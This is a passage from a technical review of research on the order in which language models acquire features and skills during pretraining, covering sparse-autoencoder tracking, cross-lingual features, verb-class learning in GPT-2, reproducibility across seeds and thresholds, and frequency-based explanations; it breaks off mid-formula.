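SAE-Track, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains a sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint and starts each later autoencoder from the weights of the previous one. In one run on a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 or 15 million. Because each autoencoder's dictionary of features begins as a copy of the previous one, an entry usually keeps its number, but some entries shift from one token to another or to a broader concept. This could happen either because the model's feature changed or because retraining reused an entry whose feature had faded.

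To measure how far a feature has formed, the researchers take the 25 token occurrences that activate it most at the end of training and look up their hidden states at every earlier checkpoint. The progress of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$ is

$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{sim}}\big(A_i^t\big)-\overline{\mathrm{sim}}\big(A_{\text{random}}\big)$$

Here $A_i^t$ is the set of 25 hidden states, $A_{\text{random}}$ is a set of hidden states for randomly chosen tokens, and the bar is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose a security feature is most active at "lock", "guard" and "password". If their hidden states have an average similarity of 0.12 at step 0, and those of random tokens have 0.10, the progress is 0.02. If the average for the security tokens is 0.60 at the end and the random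 average is still 0.10, the progress is 0.50.

Token-level features typically have high values on this measure from the start, while concept-level features start lower and rise gradually. The high starting values are expected because even an untrained network gives all occurrences of a token similar hidden states. The rise for concept-level features is more informative because it shows the model learning to treat different tokens alike. However, the measure doesn't show that the model learned particular tokens before general categories.

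Features for different forms of one word, such as "utilizing" and "utilized", fall in between. If 10 of the 25 occurrences are one form and 15 are the other, 150 of the 300 possible pairs compare a form with itself, which raises the average at step 0. The starting value therefore depends on how many different tokens a feature covers.

Training the dictionaries forwards through the checkpoints could itself favour this result, since early token-level features might fill the dictionary and leave little room for later ones. Xu and colleagues checked this by starting from the final checkpoint and working backwards, and the curves looked much the same. They also found similar results for other Pythia models and for a Stanford group's GPT-2 models. The one exception is a small GPT-2 model in which the hidden states of all tokens point in nearly the same direction for a time early in training, so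 the progress of every feature drops to almost zero.

Such a collapse might explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. Xu and colleagues find clear token-level features at step 0, yet the features that Inaba and colleagues show from step 100 are uninterpretable. If the hidden states of the Japanese-English model also became nearly identical early on, a dictionary would have had trouble separating tokens. But Xu and colleagues describe the collapse as specific to certain models, so this explanation would need checking.

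### Features shared between languages

A feature that activates on both a word and its translation is more abstract than one limited to a single language. Bayazit and colleagues looked for such features in BLOOM-1B, using a crosscoder for the checkpoints at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. They chose the features that most affect subject-verb agreement in English and French, then noted which languages appear in the texts that activate each one. The table shows each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect, the same measure they used for Pythia-1B.

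| What the feature detects | Languages | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Plural nouns | Six | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| The word "that" | English | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Words for a boss, such as "chief" and "jefe" | Five | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Relative pronouns | Five | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Names | Six | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

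Bayazit and colleagues conclude that detectors for single languages gradually merge into cross-lingual ones. The table only partly supports this. In line with this conclusion, the English main-verb feature matters mostly at 6 billion tokens and the six-language feature for names mostly at the end of training. But the plural-noun feature, which covers six languages including Arabic and Hindi, also matters mostly at 6 billion tokens.

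Much of the merging may happen earlier. In a separate comparison of the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, the earlier one has French-only features, such as a detector for "et" ("and"). The later one has a feature for "who", "that" and their equivalents in five languages, and another for verbs of liking in several languages. These checkpoints are more than 5 billion tokens apart, which is more training than Pythia-1B needs to learn agreement.

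To measure overlap without relying on labels, the researchers took the ten features with the largest effects on number agreement in each of six languages and counted how many the languages shared. The overlap is moderate at 6 billion tokens, dips slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and is clearly higher at 341 billion. Accuracy is about the same at the last two checkpoints, so the languages came to share more features after the model had stopped improving at the task.

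Hindi and Arabic share fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi does share detect punctuation and parentheses. Bayazit and colleagues point out that agreement in Hindi can involve the object as well as the subject. A feature can become general across languages only if their grammars share something it can detect.

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about meaning by tracking individual neurons. Over pretraining, the representations of different languages become more aligned, and particular neurons begin to respond to the same concept in several languages.

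### Complexity scores

Ge and colleagues tested the connection between generality and timing on a sample of 100 features that form during training. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the ten texts that activate each feature most and had it rate the feature from 1 to 5. Features that peak later tend to have higher ratings (r = 0.309, p = 0.002).

The ratings are called complexity scores, but the instructions mostly describe abstraction. A feature for one specific word gets 1, one for synonyms or words of the same class gets 2, and one for diverse contexts with a common theme gets 5. Under these rules, a previous-token feature could get a high score just because it is active at many different words.

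The correlation is real but modest, with differences in the scores accounting for about 10% of the variance in when features peak. With 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.48. Errors by the language model would usually weaken the correlation, but the scoring could also exaggerate it if the texts for late features are easier to summarise under a broad theme. The sample leaves out features that exist before training, so they can't have produced the result.

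### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026) present the opposite case in *Humans and transformer LMs*. They asked which of two kinds of theory about how children learn language better describes GPT-2. In the first, children learn general patterns early and use them to learn new words. In the second, children first store particular examples, called exemplars, and generalise from them gradually.

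They compared 35 dative verbs, such as "give" and "sell", with 36 motion verbs, such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but a recipient usually follows after a dative verb and a place after a motion verb. The researchers collected about 3,800 sentence beginnings that end in "to the" and recorded the model's predictions for the next token. They averaged these predictions for each verb, then compared every pair of verbs by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

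$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=H\Big(\frac{P+Q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two verbs' average predictions, and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and at most about 0.69.

Suppose the only possible next words are "family" and "airport", and a model assigns "family" a probability of 80% after "give", 65% after "sell" and 20% after "walk". The average of the predictions for "give" and "walk" is 50% for each word, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.500, so the divergence between them is the difference, 0.193. The divergence is 0.108 between "sell" and "walk", and 0.014 between "give" and "sell". The predictions reflect the verb classes, because the two dative verbs are much closer to each other than either is to "walk".

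Jian and Manning tracked knowledge of verb classes and of single verbs across the checkpoints. They counted a verb as classified when a statistical test showed that the model's predictions for it were closer to those for its own class than to those for the other class. They took a growing average divergence between verbs of the same class as evidence of knowledge of single verbs. The dative and motion classes separate 50 steps before verbs within either class begin to diverge, and the separation is clear by step 300. Differences between verbs of the same class then keep growing until the end of training, while the difference between the classes peaks at step 3,000.

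The lead of 50 steps is the smallest that could be measured in these models. Xu and colleagues, who use the same GPT-2 series, list its checkpoints as 50 steps apart at this stage, so the true lead could be anything up to 100 steps. For two other classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both changes appear at the same time. The results held in three runs with different seeds, and single verbs did not diverge first in any of the classes.

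The sentences may have made the classes easy to separate. In the example "gave away free burritos to the", an object comes between the verb and "to", while "goes to the" has no object. The model could therefore have used the word before "to" to predict whether a recipient or a place would follow, without knowing much about the verb.

Jian and Manning built a baseline to find out what a learner that only stores examples would do. It uses counts of the words that occur with each verb in the training text. In this baseline, verbs of the same class first drift apart because each has occurred with different words, then become more alike as the counts grow. The classes separate only after that. In GPT-2, verbs of the same class do not go through this initial drift.

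They also tested two syntactic distinctions, and found that each appears for a whole class of verbs as soon as it appears for any single case. Across three runs, the distinctions emerge in the same sequence:

| Distinction | Example | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb takes an object | "The truck hadn't astounded" or "fallen" | Before step 100 |
| Verb classes | "give" or "go" | After step 100 |
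| Relative clauses | "The person that they sold the land to" | Around steps 950 to 1,900 |

This sequence goes from syntax to semantics and back, so syntax doesn't simply come before semantics. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order may reflect how often each construction occurs. The model also seems to learn relative clauses for one verb class at a time, since the median onset is step 950 for verbs like "meet" and step 1,900 for dative verbs.

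### Memorisers that seem to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied that the order of these two onsets is weak evidence about how a model learns. They simulated learners that store each verb's continuations separately and share nothing between verbs, so the learners can't form classes. Under the same kind of test, some of them still seem to learn classes first.

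The simplest learner starts by giving every word the same probability and moves smoothly towards each verb's true distribution. Applied to the three verbs above, with two possible next words, it produces these divergences:

| Stage of learning | "give" and "sell" | "give" and "walk" | "sell" and "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the way | 0.0005 | 0.0072 | 0.0041 |
| Halfway | 0.0030 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
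| Complete | 0.014 | 0.193 | 0.108 |

The test for classes is relative, requiring only that verbs of different classes be further apart than verbs of the same class. This is true in every row, so with enough verbs the test would succeed almost immediately. The test for single verbs, as Houghton and Kapatsinski apply it, requires an average divergence above 0.01, which "give" and "sell" reach only near the end. The classes seem to come first because the two tests have different standards. This learner showed classes first in 85% of 5,400 simulations with larger vocabularies.

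A second learner counts words and can react strongly or weakly to each one. Its estimate for word $w$ after $n$ observations of a verb is

$$\hat P(w)=\frac{\text{count}(w)+k}{n+kV}$$

where $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary and $k$ is a constant added to every count. With 1,000 words, a single observation raises that word's probability to 9% if $k$ is 0.01, but only to 0.2% if $k$ is 1. With a small $k$, two verbs of one class look very different as soon as they have occurred with different words. In the simulations, single verbs came first about 99% of the time for $k$ = 0.01, while classes came first 70% of the time for $k$ = 1. At $k$ = 0.5, the value in Jian and Manning's baseline, the two orders were about equally common, although the real vocabulary is much larger.

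The baseline may therefore differ from GPT-2 because it is more sensitive to single examples, rather than because GPT-2 is biased towards abstractions. Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that the simulations, which use invented distributions, don't show that GPT-2 is a memoriser. The simulations do show that the order of the onsets can't settle the question. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the question is well posed for neural networks, since learning which words follow "give" already includes learning most of what "give" has in common with "sell".

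### Whether the two findings conflict

The dictionary studies measure how many features in a middle layer are specific and how many are general, while the verb study measures the model's predictions. Both results could therefore be true of one model at the same checkpoint.

A model could distinguish general classes in its output using very few features. One direction that separates recipients from places would be enough to distinguish dative verbs from motion verbs. If a dictionary of 32,768 entries contained 50 abstract features, a random sample of 100 entries would miss all of them 86% of the time. Inaba and colleagues could therefore find almost only token-level features in a model whose predictions already followed several general classes.

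The model's output could even reflect verb classes without any abstract feature. If training links the separate token-level features for "give" and "sell" to the same likely next words, the predictions after the two verbs become alike, even though the hidden states don't represent the verbs as one class. Ge and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. In a run from the same GPT-2 series, most features in their crosscoder start forming around step 1,000, well after the verb classes separate in the output. However, word categories appear early in Pythia's readout, and probes detect subject number early, which suggests that some general information already exists by then and that a crosscoder may miss it.

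Those who think abstraction comes early could also object that counting features is the wrong measure, because early dictionaries mostly reflect token identity, which is present in the network before training. Those who hold the opposite view could answer that we can never tell from predictions alone whether a model has a general category or many similar entries for single words.

A fairer comparison would apply a relative test to knowledge of both verb classes and single verbs. Researchers could divide each verb's sentences into two equal sets and test whether GPT-2's predictions for the verb in one set are closer to its predictions for the same verb in the other set than to its predictions for other verbs in the class. If GPT-2 still separated classes before it passed this test for single verbs, unequal thresholds couldn't explain the order.

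An experiment with an invented verb would address the memorisation objection more directly. Researchers could take checkpoints from before and after the verb classes separate and train each on a few sentences such as "She blicked the keys to the guard". They would then test whether recipients that never followed "blicked", such as "family", become more likely after "blicked the keys to the" than after the same phrase with an invented motion verb. A model that stores each verb separately would have no basis for predicting these new recipients. Jian and Manning mention earlier work with invented words, but it tested only fully trained models.

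Removing features at the same checkpoints would show what the generalisation depends on. If removing a single feature stopped the model from predicting recipients after "give", "sell" and "blicked", the model would have a general category at that point in training. If each verb depended on its own feature, the model would make similar predictions for all three without having a general category for them.

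## How far the order repeats across runs, sizes and training data

Most of the timings given so far come from one training run of one model, so the order they show may be particular to that run. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports on models of six sizes, each trained with three seeds. The point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but models learned easy tasks early and hard tasks late with every seed.

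Two models can learn broad classes of features in the same order without learning the individual features in the same order. For example, both might learn most of syntax before most facts about the world, while one learns plural nouns before prepositions and the other does the reverse. The proposed order is about classes, so it could hold in both models.

### Rank correlation

Researchers usually measure agreement between two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each date with its rank and so ignores how far apart the dates are. This table gives invented dates for five skills in two models.

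| Skill | Step in model A | Step in model B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated word | 500 | 3,000 | 1 | 2 |
| "The keys are" | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| "The keys to the cabinet are" | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Meaning of "let alone" | 20,000 | 90,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Capitals of countries | 40,000 | 60,000 | 5 | 4 |

With $n$ skills and a difference $d$ between the two ranks of each skill, the rank correlation is

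$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 (ignoring signs), so their squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 would mean identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 exactly opposite orders. Model B learns every skill later than model A, by a factor of 1.5 to 6, but this doesn't affect the correlation.

The correlation can be high simply because both models learn the broad classes of skills in the same order. Both learn the first three skills, which concern copying and grammar, before the last two, which concern meaning and facts. If each model learned the skills within these two groups in a random order, the correlation would still average 0.75. A list that runs from very easy to very hard skills will therefore produce a high correlation even if the models learn skills of similar difficulty in different orders.

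### Runs that differ only in their seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of repeated runs. It adds nine new runs of each Pythia model with 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size with the originals. Each new run has different starting weights and a different arrangement of the training text, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

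At every size, they used the codelength method described earlier to measure how well probes could read seven properties from the hidden states, including part of speech, dependencies, named entities, sentiment and topic. Probe scores start to improve around step 1,000, and for most tasks they level off around step 10,000. The curves are similar across seeds, and those for different model sizes have an average correlation of 0.99.

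That correlation doesn't show that the models learn the tasks in the same order. The researchers joined the scores for all tasks and checkpoints into one long series per model. These series will correlate strongly if the models' scores rise over the same period and the same tasks end with high scores. Two models could learn part of speech and named entities in opposite orders within that period and still have a high correlation. Since the syntactic and semantic tasks all improve in the same period, these results are better evidence that the models learn the tasks at the same time than that they learn them in the same order.

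The shared timing may also depend on the training recipe, which is the same in all 50 runs. The probes' directions change fastest around step 2,000, shortly after warmup ends, and van der Wal and colleagues note that the rate of change roughly follows the learning rate. Model size mainly affects how much the models eventually learn. Models with more than 100 million weights end with better codelengths than smaller ones on semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, but with similar ones on syntactic tasks.

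Agreement on individual answers is weaker. The researchers measured it on multiple-choice science questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more than chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Between runs with different seeds, kappa peaks at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and falls to about 0.5 by step 10,000. The researchers suspect agreement is high at first because all the models start out choosing the same wrong answers.

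Two of the 50 runs, both of the 410-million-weight model, were unstable, with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. The 48 stable runs pass through the states without going back, but the two unstable runs return to earlier states. The timing of the changes depends on model size. The first change comes at step 2,000 in the model with 160 million weights and at about step 7,000 in the one with 31 million. Because the states describe the weights as a whole, they can't show whether features for plural nouns or word meanings emerge in the same order.

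Two studies of GPT-2 models compare when models learn much more specific things. In the earlier one, *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 models on a small Wikipedia corpus, varying only the seed. They tested each model every 100 steps on 96 sets of sentence pairs, mostly from BLiMP and similar benchmarks. Every model finished above chance on 64 of these sets. For each model, they ranked these 64 sets by the step at which accuracy reached 90% of its final value. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.743.

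The models started learning new skills before they had finished earlier ones. When the researchers divided the sets into early, middle and late groups, 95% of the tests were improving within the first 300 steps. The order therefore mostly reflects when the models finished learning each skill, since they started learning nearly all of them at about the same time.

Evanson and colleagues also compared three kinds of agreement that children learn in sequence, which are agreement in simple sentences, in questions and across a relative clause. The order matched that of children in 46 of the 48 models. But many test sentences contain a second noun with the same number as the subject, so a model can get them right with the shortcut of making the verb agree with the nearest noun. On relative-clause sentences where the two nouns differ in number, the models never rose above chance. The time recorded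 for the third kind of agreement therefore shows when the models picked up this shortcut, since they did not learn agreement across a relative clause.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, compared training runs on individual predictions. They trained five GPT-2 models with different seeds, saved 222 checkpoints of each, and recorded the loss on a million tokens in context. They dated each prediction to the step at which its smoothed loss had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. These dates had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. Unlike a rank correlation, this one, calculated on a logarithmic scale, depends on how far apart the dates are as well as their order.

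A token's whole learning curve in one run is also typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of the curves for other tokens. Many curves contain sudden rises and falls, which often recur in all five runs even though each run used a different order of training text. Word frequency accounts for 76% of the variance in when tokens are learned, so it may explain much of the similarity in timing across runs.

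The runs also pass through the n-gram stages in the same order. Their predictions most resemble unigram statistics around step 1,000, then the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences in turn. The five models are most alike at the unigram stage. They diverge slightly until they approach the five-token stage, then become more alike again for the rest of training.

The timing of these stages doesn't carry over to other models. In Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models, step 1,000 comes after 33 million tokens, because each step processes little text. The Pythia models that Wang and colleagues tested match unigram statistics most closely at step 128 or 256, after about 270 to 540 million tokens. The GPT-2 models therefore reach this stage at a later step but after fewer tokens.

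### Size, architecture and training text

Before these large sets of runs existed, *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* compared 4-layer GPT-2 models, 12-layer GPT-2 models and Transformer-XL, a transformer that can reuse information from earlier stretches of text. The researchers correlated different checkpoints' accuracies across the 67 BLiMP sets, but did not identify when the models learned each construction.

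Because the models learn at different speeds, the researchers compared checkpoints with the same perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with the loss, rather than checkpoints from the same step. At equal perplexity, the profiles of the small and large GPT-2 models have a correlation above 0.9. The profile of a given large-model checkpoint is most similar to that of the small-model checkpoint with about the same average accuracy. The researchers conclude that learning follows roughly one path, so a model's average accuracy is enough to predict which constructions it handles well.

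The researchers trained more 4-layer models on web pages, film subtitles and news. Models trained on different texts had less similar profiles than models with different seeds, but the difference shrank as training went on. As a check, they tested models that only count sequences of up to five words. These had clearly different profiles from neural models of similar accuracy, so BLiMP doesn't produce the same pattern for every model.

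Some of the similarity between accuracy profiles comes from word frequency. A unigram model gets every pair right on 7 of the 67 sets and every pair wrong on 8 others. Any model that strongly prefers common words will have similar accuracies on these 15 sets, which raises the correlation between profiles. This matters most early in training, because the neural models' resemblance to the unigram model soon fades.

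*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* extends the comparison to 1,418 checkpoints, including checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For this study, the researchers trained 18 small models on the same text in the same order, using the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at each earlier token.

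At each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the log-probability that the model gives to a word from three simple quantities:

$$\log p(w)\approx a\,U+b\,F+c\,S+k$$

Here $U$ is the log-frequency of the word and $F$ is its log-probability given the four words before it, estimated from counts. $S$ is the similarity between the word's meaning and the average meaning of the preceding words, measured with separate word vectors. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ show how closely the model's predictions follow each quantity when the other two are held constant, and $k$ is a constant.

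The weights change in the same sequence in every model. The weight on frequency rises sharply at first, then falls while the weight on five-word sequences rises, and finally all the weights settle. When the weight on frequency peaks, the formula explains between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models also correlate with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

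The weight on similarity in meaning rises together with the weight on frequency, before the weight on five-word sequences. Given a passage about locks and guards, all of these models would therefore start to favour related words very early in training. This goes against the idea that semantic features come last, though it involves only a crude kind of meaning. The word vectors are based on which words occur near each other, so a model could show this pattern by learning loose associations between words.

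The point in training at which each phase begins varies between models without a simple rule. Larger Pythia models generally reach each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 sizes is earlier than the larger. Models trained on the web collection OpenWebText generally enter the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, and each of their steps processes only a quarter as much text, so the gap is wider when measured in tokens. By the end of training, larger models rely less on word frequency than smaller ones.

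These results are better evidence about different architectures than about the later parts of the proposed order. The Mamba and RWKV models have at most 169 million weights and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, the amount Pythia has processed by step 1,000.

### Dictionary features in single runs

There is much less evidence about individual features. Ge and colleagues studied one run each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Both go through the turning point described earlier, around step 1,000. But the two models were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same length of warmup, so the agreement may not extend to models trained differently.

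Ge and colleagues tested each ordering of features in only one model. The correlation between a feature's rated complexity and when it peaks comes from Pythia-160M, as does the sequence of features for agreement. The sequence from previous-token to induction and context-sensitive features comes from Pythia-6.9B. Ge and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to other architectures and training texts.

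Bayazit and colleagues compared three model families, again with one training run each. The table shows when agreement appeared in the models' output.

| Model | Accuracy rises | Accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens | About 4 billion tokens |
| OLMo-1B | By 2 billion tokens | About 33 billion tokens |
| BLOOM-1B | By 6 billion tokens | About 55 billion tokens |

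The points in training at which accuracy levels off differ by more than a factor of ten. Some of this difference comes from the tests, since BLOOM's covered several languages. The last BLOOM checkpoint selected before 6 billion tokens is at 550 million, so its accuracy could also have begun rising much earlier than 6 billion.

Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B both shift from features for specific tokens to features for grammatical categories. But the timing differs for at least one feature, the one for nouns formed from verbs, which matters late in Pythia-1B and early in OLMo-1B. The researchers matched this feature across the two models by its written labels, so it may not be quite the same feature in both.

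The researchers fit crosscoders with three different seeds, and these reconstructed the hidden states about equally well. This tests how stable the crosscoders are, but only new training runs of the language models could show whether the features would appear in the same order again.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of orders across model families. Its implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the more complex ones that combine them. The study tested this on 91 tasks, using models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from the Pythia and OLMo families and the LLM360 project. The two LLM360 models learned from very different mixtures of ordinary text and code.

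Of the tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple tasks together. One, for example, is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines adding "-ing" with capitalisation. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model and dated each task's emergence to the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

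The rank correlation between the orders in two models averages 0.81 and ranges from 0.64 to 0.93. The lowest value is for Pythia-410M and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which differ greatly in size, training text and age. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to come first, followed by changing the case of letters, changing the form of words, and tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, with the hardest and most complex tasks last.

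The description of the method lists nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but the reported average correlation is for 45 pairs. That matches the table of correlations, which includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B. The table's entries average 0.81, as reported, and leaving out Pythia-2.8B gives 0.82, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

The hypothesis that models learn the parts of a composite task before the task itself holds less consistently. In 22 of 76 cases (29%), the composite task emerged before at least one of its parts, and in three of these it emerged before both. A composite that emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts counts in favour of the hypothesis, and such ties are likely when checkpoints are far apart.

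Some of the exceptions may come from how the tasks are built. All three cases in which a composite task emerged before both its parts involve finding a first letter. In the published examples, the simple task is to find the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites use single words. In one composite, the model must give the first letter of the English translation of "hola". The answer, "h", is also the first letter of "hola", so a model could answer correctly without translating.

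Liu and colleagues also asked whether similar tasks develop together. They represented each task by a vector, usually the average hidden state at the end of prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance in the real curves, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the predicted curves often still had the right shape, but the error in predicted accuracy grew by an average of 0.135 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

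The study can't test the early part of the proposed order because its checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, or about 10,000 Pythia steps. In Pythia, token statistics, basic syntax and broad word categories all appear before the point that corresponds to the study's second checkpoint. The tasks also require the model to follow a pattern from examples in the prompt, so even on the word-form tasks, when the model succeeds depends on more than when it learned the grammar.

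### Fixed and relative thresholds

Agreement between models depends heavily on how researchers define emergence. In a further analysis of nine models, Liu and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with relative ones, set at a given share of each model's best accuracy.

| Threshold | Average rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% accuracy for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
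| 50% of the model's best accuracy | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

They argue that relative thresholds produce meaningless learning times for tasks that a model never learns. If a weak model's best accuracy is 4%, it passes the 50% relative threshold at 2%, perhaps very early in training. Chang and colleagues found the same problem in individual predictions. Some of the rarest word sequences seemed to be learned extremely early, but predictions for nearly all of these never became more than slightly better than chance.

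Fixed accuracy thresholds can make differences in difficulty look like differences in timing. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, 80% and 60% on three tasks, at the same relative pace. It reaches 50% accuracy after half of its total gain on the first task, after 62.5% of it on the second and after 83% on the third. A relative threshold, such as half of the total gain on each task, would place all three at the same point in training. With a fixed threshold, two models could seem to learn tasks in the same order only because the same tasks are hard for both.

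Tasks that never pass a fixed threshold can raise the correlation further, because Liu and colleagues rank them all as tied for last. If two models failed the same 25 of 100 tasks and learned the other 75 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would average about 0.57. With 50 shared failures, it would average about 0.86. In the study, accuracy on the composites that involve reversing a word usually stays at zero, but it is unclear how much these failures contribute to the average of 0.81.

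Relative thresholds give more consistent results when the models are similar. For the three Pythia models in this analysis, the correlations at 50% of best accuracy average 0.81, whereas the correlation between Pythia-1.4B and the largest OLMo-2 is 0.085. The order is also fairly consistent on a relative threshold across the 48 GPT-2 models of Evanson and colleagues, which differ only in their seed.

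Whether to use a fixed or a relative threshold depends on what the order is supposed to describe. A fixed threshold shows when a skill becomes reliable enough to use, and a relative one shows when most of the learning takes place. Two of the probing studies behind the claim that syntax precedes semantics used relative thresholds, which give the dates that agree least between very different models.

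### Comparisons that are still missing

Nobody has yet compared the order in which individual dictionary features emerge across many seeds. All 50 PolyPythias runs are public, so the checkpoints for such a study exist. Researchers could fit one crosscoder to several runs at once, rank the shared features by onset or peak in each run, and correlate the rankings between runs, both within each class and overall. The main obstacle is compute, which grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ten runs with the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used would require 320 sets of hidden states, ten times as many as their crosscoders had.

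For larger models, researchers don't even have the runs they would need to check whether the order repeats. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights. Another group trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues report that the intermediate checkpoints are not public. The largest model in any of the comparisons above has 13 billion weights, and the companies that train the most capable current models don't release their checkpoints.

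The comparisons also rest almost entirely on English. The studies of Chinese and Romanian described earlier used different tests and models, so the timings they report can't be compared with those for English. In BLOOM-1B, the features that matter for Hindi agreement carry more information about the object and about verbal aspect, such as whether an action is complete, than those for English and French. A common order for all three languages would have to leave such features out or match them with features that have a different function.

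## Explanations of the order

Models with different seeds, sizes and training texts often learn broad classes of skills in a similar order, so chance alone can't explain it. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Common patterns may come first because learning them lowers the loss most. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights at each step, may fit simple patterns before complicated ones even if both are equally common. Some features may be built from others and so have to come later. Features that help predict the next token may also develop more easily than features that only help with tokens further on.

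All four explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results if researchers change the training text or block part of the training signal.

### Frequency and payoff

Training lowers the average loss, so a pattern's effect on the weights depends on how many tokens it helps predict and how much it improves each prediction.

Suppose "of" makes up 2% of a text and "the" follows it 25% of the time. A model that knows only word frequencies gives "the" a probability of 5% everywhere. Learning the bigram raises this to 25% after "of". Suppose also that one token in 10,000 is a verb separated from its subject by a phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", and that learning agreement triples the probability of the right verb. The table shows how much learning each pattern reduces the loss in this invented example.

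| Pattern | Share of predictions affected | Loss saved at each | Average loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of the" | 2% | 0.225 | 0.0045 |
| Agreement across a phrase | 0.01% | 1.10 | 0.00011 |

Learning agreement across a phrase lowers the loss about five times as much per occurrence as learning the bigram, but the bigram is so much more common that learning it lowers the average loss about 40 times as much. If the reduction in average loss determines the order, the model should learn the bigram first, and making agreement more common should make the model learn it earlier.

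*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory along these lines. The theory assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta, such as single facts or basic skills, each of which the model has either learned or not. It also assumes that a few quanta are useful constantly and most only rarely, and that models learn the most useful ones first. In one version, the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, so a quantum that is useful a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn.

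In one experiment, a network was trained on 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The tasks were equally complex but differed in frequency, and the network learned them roughly from the most to the least common. The loss on each task plateaued before dropping, but the average loss across tasks fell smoothly.

Language fits the theory less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of just one, which suggests that a typical prediction depends on several quanta. The assumption about learning times may also be too strict. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps.

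Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, dated the learning of individual tokens in real text. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of English, Chinese, mathematics and code, and tracked its loss on each token in a fixed set of passages. The loss on a token typically stays high, drops over a short stretch of training and then levels off. They described this with the curve

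$$\ell(t)\approx \ell_{\text{end}}+\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\lambda(t-\tau)}}$$

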